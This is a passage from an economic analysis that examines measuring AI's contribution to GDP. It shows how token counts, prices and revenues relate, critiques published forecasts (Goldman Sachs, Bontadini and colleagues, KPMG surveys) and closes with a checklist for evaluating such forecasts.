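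Their table also gives the result in 2023 dollars, with AI GDP rising from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, about the size of the US economy. This growth is a poor measure of economic value, because nobody would have bought $31 trillion of AI services at 2023 prices. People use far more AI because it has become cheap, and many of the extra uses are worth little more than their current price. The figure is better read as growth in what AI systems could produce.

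Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark gains may not turn into economic value, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. As an upper bound, they estimate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output.

Four percent of a $31 trillion economy is about $1.2 trillion, more than seven times the framework's $164 billion estimate of the value of the year's AI services. Gains that large would probably show up in productivity statistics, but total factor productivity grew only about 0.6 percent a year between 2021 and 2024. The full gain need not reach final output because, as in the tax adviser's case, software that is 16 times as capable doesn't produce 16 times as many tax returns.

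Korinek and McKelvey are concerned about future errors in measuring AI, and don't claim that today's errors are large enough to change headline GDP materially. Better computer chips and free internet services raised output only as far as people had time to use them and work to use them for, which kept the measurement errors modest. AI may be able to replace human labor instead of assisting it, which would weaken that limit. They argue for tracking AI's capacity now because governments would need years to build the statistics, and a finance ministry that relies on income and payroll taxes would want warning before wages started to shrink as a share of the economy.

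## Forecasting AI's economic weight from usage figures

A government that wants early warning of AI's effects on the economy needs a forecast, and the most up-to-date figures to base one on are token counts and AI companies' revenues. Neither is close to value added, because token counts leave out prices and revenues include what AI companies pay one another and their suppliers.

### From tasks to value added

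Customers' spending on AI is the product of four terms:

spending = tasks × calls per task × tokens per call × effective price

Multiplying the first three terms gives total tokens. To get from spending to the AI provider's value added, the analyst multiplies by the share of spending left after the provider has paid for purchased inputs, such as rented computing. In this example, a provider's customers double the number of tasks they give to agents:

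| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 2 million | 2 |
| Calls per task | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Tokens per call | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 |
| **Total tokens** | **200 billion** | **2 trillion** | **10** |
| Effective price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.30 | 0.3 |
| **Spending** | **$200,000** | **$600,000** | **3** |
| Share left after purchased inputs | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |
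| **Provider's value added** | **$100,000** | **$240,000** | **2.4** |

Tokens per task rise 5-fold and the price per token falls 70 percent, so the cost per task rises by half, from $0.20 to $0.30. A forecaster who expected spending to grow as fast as tokens would predict $2 million for the second year, 3.3 times the true figure. The error would compound with each year of such growth, and after three years tokens would be up 1,000-fold, spending 27-fold and tasks 8-fold.

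Value added grows more slowly than spending here because the provider's input costs fall less than its price does. Inputs cost $0.50 per million tokens in the first year and $0.18 in the second. Even the $140,000 increase in value added may not raise GDP, because it can be offset by a fall in business customers' value added.

The terms also affect one another. Bain's *How token economics will change opex* reports that model prices fall roughly tenfold with each generation, but the effective cost of a task often stays flat, partly because customers move to the newest model. Where that holds, spending grows only as fast as the number of tasks, which can't be determined from token totals.

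### When tokens fall but output doesn't

Changes in agent software can also make a healthy business look like a slump. The 40-turn coding run described earlier read 1.76 million input tokens, and its input bill was equal to 251,000 full-price tokens. Suppose the software now replaces the history with a short summary every ten turns. Leaving aside the summaries themselves, the run becomes four ten-turn runs, which read 560,000 tokens and cost 140,000. Over the same year, customers also run half as many tasks again:

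| | Old software | New software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Input tokens | 176 million | 84 million | −52% |
| Input bill, in full-price tokens | 25.1 million | 21.0 million | −16% |

Anyone following the token count would report that AI use had halved.

Token counts can fall while spending rises. If the software instead drops the oldest text at every turn to keep each call within 25,000 tokens, the run reads about 890,000 tokens, half as many as before. But only the starting prompt still matches the cache, so the provider charges full price for the rest of the input in each later call. The input bill rises to the equivalent of about 634,000 full-price tokens, 2.5 times the original.

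The effect of better caching on reported token totals depends on whether the provider counts cached tokens. If the cached share of input rises from 85 to 95 percent, the average input price falls 38 percent. A total that includes cached tokens doesn't change, while one that excludes them falls by two-thirds.

Companies already make changes like these. PPC Land (2026) describes an ad-buying system whose developers replaced twelve tool calls with one buyer agent to save tokens. A count of those calls would fall sharply, though the system does the same job.

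A change in billing could make such cuts more common. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work. OpenAI would then keep whatever it saved by using fewer tokens per job, so its revenue could grow while its token count fell.

### Goldman Sachs's 24-fold rise in tokens

According to Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), global token consumption will rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. The bank's analysts simulated agents doing common jobs, such as booking travel and handling customers' calls, and counted the tokens. They also made assumptions about adoption, including that 12 percent of knowledge workers will use agents by 2030. The forecast therefore covers tasks, calls per task and tokens per call, but not prices, and Goldman Sachs doesn't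 convert it into revenue.

Most of the forecast growth comes from tokens per query. Digital Citizen's *Goldman Sachs expects agentic AI to drive a huge jump* reports that the bank expects AI queries to rise from 5 billion in 2025 to 23 billion in 2030, with agents making about 30 percent of them. Even if all of that 4.6-fold growth came after 2026, tokens per query would have to rise 5.2-fold. If queries grew at a steady rate, the rise would have to be about 7-fold. A change in software, like the ten-turn summaries above, could undo this part of the forecast.

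What happens to spending depends on the price:

| Annual fall in the effective price | Spending in 2030, as a multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| 30% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 55% | 1.0 |
| 65% | 0.4 |

Goldman Sachs estimates that chipmakers' cost per token falls 60 to 70 percent a year. If prices fell that fast until 2030, customers would spend 39 to 81 percent less than in 2026 while using 24 times as many tokens. The bank expects prices to fall more slowly than costs, which would widen cloud companies' profit margins.

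Recent price declines are both above and below the 55 percent break-even rate. Bain's figure for 2025 was 50 percent. Ramp's effective price has fallen 41 percent since March 2026, or roughly 65 percent a year, although measuring from a peak exaggerates the trend. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Kharazian warns that growth in volume may not offset the fall.

Adoption also depends on price. Goldman Sachs found that a real-time voice agent currently costs more than a human doing the same work. Call centers are therefore unlikely to adopt such agents until the price drops, which would reduce the revenue from each call.

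Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 24-fold rise to 120 quadrillion tokens a month implies a starting point of 5 quadrillion a month in 2026, but China's official count alone was more than 15 quadrillion a month by June. Goldman Sachs must be counting something narrower, so multiplying the Chinese or Google totals by 24 would be a mistake.

Other forecasts for 2030 start from different levels and end much higher. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, relays one from SanDisk, which makes data storage products. 中财网's *AI Token爆发式增长 云巨头迎万亿风口* (2026) describes another, from a research note that it doesn't name. Converted to months of 30 days, they compare as follows:

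| Forecast | Starting level, per month | 2030 level, per month | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 5 quadrillion (2026) | 120 quadrillion | 24 |
| Research note | 6.8 quadrillion (2025, implied by its growth rate) | Over 260 quadrillion | 38 |
| SanDisk | 13 quadrillion (2026) | 822 quadrillion | 63 |

The highest forecast for 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest, so an analyst shouldn't base a GDP estimate on any single forecast.

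### From $72 billion to $1.9 trillion

Bontadini and colleagues project that worldwide revenue from AI software and services will grow from $72 billion in 2025 to about $1.9 trillion in 2035, or 39 percent a year. They extrapolate revenue for each layer of the industry from industry sources, so the projection doesn't separate tasks, tokens and prices. They present the result as an illustration of scale and warn that it is very uncertain.

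By their own price index, the quality-adjusted price of AI fell 38.5 percent a year. If that continued, revenue could grow 39 percent a year only if customers bought 2.26 times as much AI each year as the year before (1.39 ÷ 0.615), or about 3,400 times as much after ten years. If volume only doubled each year, revenue in 2035 would be about $570 billion.

The projection therefore depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is a case of the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Spending rises only if the quantity bought grows by more than enough to offset the lower price. Token use grew that much in 2025, but better models and new agent software also raised demand, so the response to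 price alone was probably smaller.

The $1.9 trillion forecast for 2035 includes AI companies' sales to one another. If the shares assumed earlier for 2025 still held, those sales would make up about $790 billion of it, and outside customers would pay about $1.1 trillion. If only the application layer sold to outside customers, they would pay $650 billion.

Some of the growth in AI revenue also comes from relabeling. Bontadini and colleagues expect the whole software market to nearly double, from $1.24 trillion to $2.43 trillion, while software without AI features disappears as a category. When a vendor adds an AI assistant to its accounting program, the program's revenue can move into an AI category even if customers pay the same price. Revenue outside the four AI layers falls by about $650 billion in the projection, so about a third of the gain in AI revenue replaces or relabels existing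 revenue. The total software market grows only 7 percent a year, and that rate is a much better guide to what the projection would mean for GDP.

The projection could still be too low, at least for the next few years. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, more than the growth projected for a full year.

### Are companies cutting back?

PPC Land cites a KPMG finding from August 2026 that 49 percent of business leaders had scaled back AI agents because the costs exceeded the value. The figure comes from KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries. KPMG collected the answers between April 28 and May 25, so they don't reflect how companies reacted to the summer's price cuts.

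The survey's 49 percent also combines the 24 percent of respondents that had scaled back or narrowed their use of agents with the 25 percent that had delayed or paused further rollout. A company that pauses a rollout may keep spending as much as before. Another 22 percent had questioned the decision but changed nothing.

The same leaders planned to spend an average of $188 million on AI overall in the next 12 months, up from $186 million a quarter earlier, according to KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026). The next survey, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), ran from July 23 to August 26 and found planned investment rising.

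Kelly (2026), in *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise*, reports that 89 percent of organizations surveyed by the data company Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. A redesign can mean switching to a cheaper model, which lowers the price per token and may leave the number of tasks unchanged.

Like the adoption surveys discussed earlier, these surveys count companies, not dollars. In a group of 100 companies, ten might account for 90 percent of AI spending. If 49 of the other 90 cut their AI bills by a fifth, total spending would fall about 1 percent, while the same cut by the ten biggest spenders would lower it 18 percent.

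AI spending is concentrated among a small share of customers. TechInformed (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of AI adopters among Ramp's customers spent $7,401 per employee a month, while the median adopter spent $12. In *Tokenbudgeting our conversations*, SemiAnalysis estimates that customers in the top tenth account for most API revenue, and it sees very little risk that they will cut back before the end of the year.

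The August drop of nearly 10 percent among Ramp's top spenders is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Ramp first put July at about $7,400 per employee, then raised the figure to $7,976 as more transactions came in. August's first estimate, $7,205, is only 2.6 percent below July's first estimate. Ramp also points out that many engineers take vacations in August.

Silicon Data's token expenditure index gives a clearer sign of a slowdown. It nearly doubled between December 2025 and its peak in May 2026, then fell almost 20 percent, 李 reports in *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象*. Silicon Data says the index combines price and usage and is a rough guide to what buyers will pay for additional use. Investors disagree about whether the fall reflects a shift to cheaper models or a limit on what customers will pay. Either way, extending the trend from December to May would have produced a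 summer forecast that was much too high.

Budgets also change how token use relates to spending. KPMG found that 40 percent of organizations had usage or token budgets. After a 41 percent price cut, a company with a fixed dollar budget can buy 69 percent more tokens, while a company that buys a fixed number of tokens spends 41 percent less. As more companies set such limits, past growth becomes a weaker guide to future spending.

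### Where token forecasts are useful

Power companies and chipmakers can use a token forecast that leaves out price, because the price customers pay affects them only by changing how much AI is used. They also have to plan early. Goldman Sachs notes that a new chip factory can take three years to build, and in May it expected chips to be scarce for at least another year.

Planners still have to convert tokens into the equipment and power they need. Goldman Sachs (2025) forecast that data centers' power use would rise to 2.75 times its 2023 level by 2030. That forecast covers more years than the 24-fold rise in tokens and includes ordinary computing, but it suggests that token growth would greatly overstate the need for power plants. If energy per token fell 40 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, a 24-fold rise in tokens would need only about 3 times as much energy. Cached tokens also place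 more of the load on memory, according to PPC Land, so a chipmaker needs to know the cached share as well as the total.

Token forecasts already influence investment. 金融界's *高盛：AI投资规模仍被低估 2030年Token消耗量或增长24倍* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs linked a possible 24-fold rise in token consumption by 2030 to demand for data centers, chips and power equipment. The bank forecast that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending would reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027, above Wall Street's forecast of about $920 billion. A token forecast that proves too high could therefore raise GDP temporarily by encouraging construction.

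Token use may also grow before revenue does, because customers on flat-rate plans pay no more for running agents until the provider switches them to metered billing. An analyst could test this by checking whether last quarter's token growth predicts this quarter's revenue growth better than last quarter's revenue growth does. A positive result would support forecasts a quarter or two ahead, but not a projection to 2030.

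### Checks for a published forecast

Most of these checks need only a calculator and the forecast itself.

1. **Identify the missing terms.** Write out tasks, calls per task, tokens per call, price and the share left after inputs, and mark the ones the forecaster estimated. Anyone who uses a token forecast as a revenue forecast is assuming that the price won't change.
2. **Recover the starting level.** Divide the final figure by the growth multiple and compare the result with a published count of the same kind of tokens. A large mismatch, like the one between Goldman Sachs's base and China's count, means that the two totals cover different things.
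3. **Find the break-even price.** For a token forecast, the annual price fall that leaves spending flat is 1 − 1/g, where g is the annual growth multiple. The research note expects tokens to grow 107 percent a year, so its break-even is 52 percent. The same note reports that the price of model calls fell from about $1.20 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.058 in June, a drop of 95 percent in three months.
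4. **Find the volume that a revenue forecast needs.** Divide the annual revenue multiple by the annual price multiple, as in 1.39 ÷ 0.615 above. If the answer is a more than twofold rise every year, the forecaster should be able to describe what buyers would do with all that extra AI.
5. **Remove internal sales and relabeled revenue.** A forecast of AI revenue should come with a forecast for the wider software market. If AI revenue grows by more dollars than the whole market does, part of the growth replaces other software.
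6. **Ask whose growth it is.** PPC Land cites OpenAI data in which output tokens roughly doubled at the typical business but rose more than 17-fold at the top tenth. A forecaster who applies the leaders' growth rate to everyone assumes that the typical business will catch up.
7. **Look for a count of finished work.** If tokens rise or fall sharply, completed tasks or revenue can show whether demand changed or only the software did. Without either, the analyst should report the change in tokens and leave the GDP forecast alone.
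8. **Test the method on the past.** Apply it to data that ended a year ago and compare the result with what happened. A method that needs a new explanation for each miss is unlikely to do better over five or ten years.
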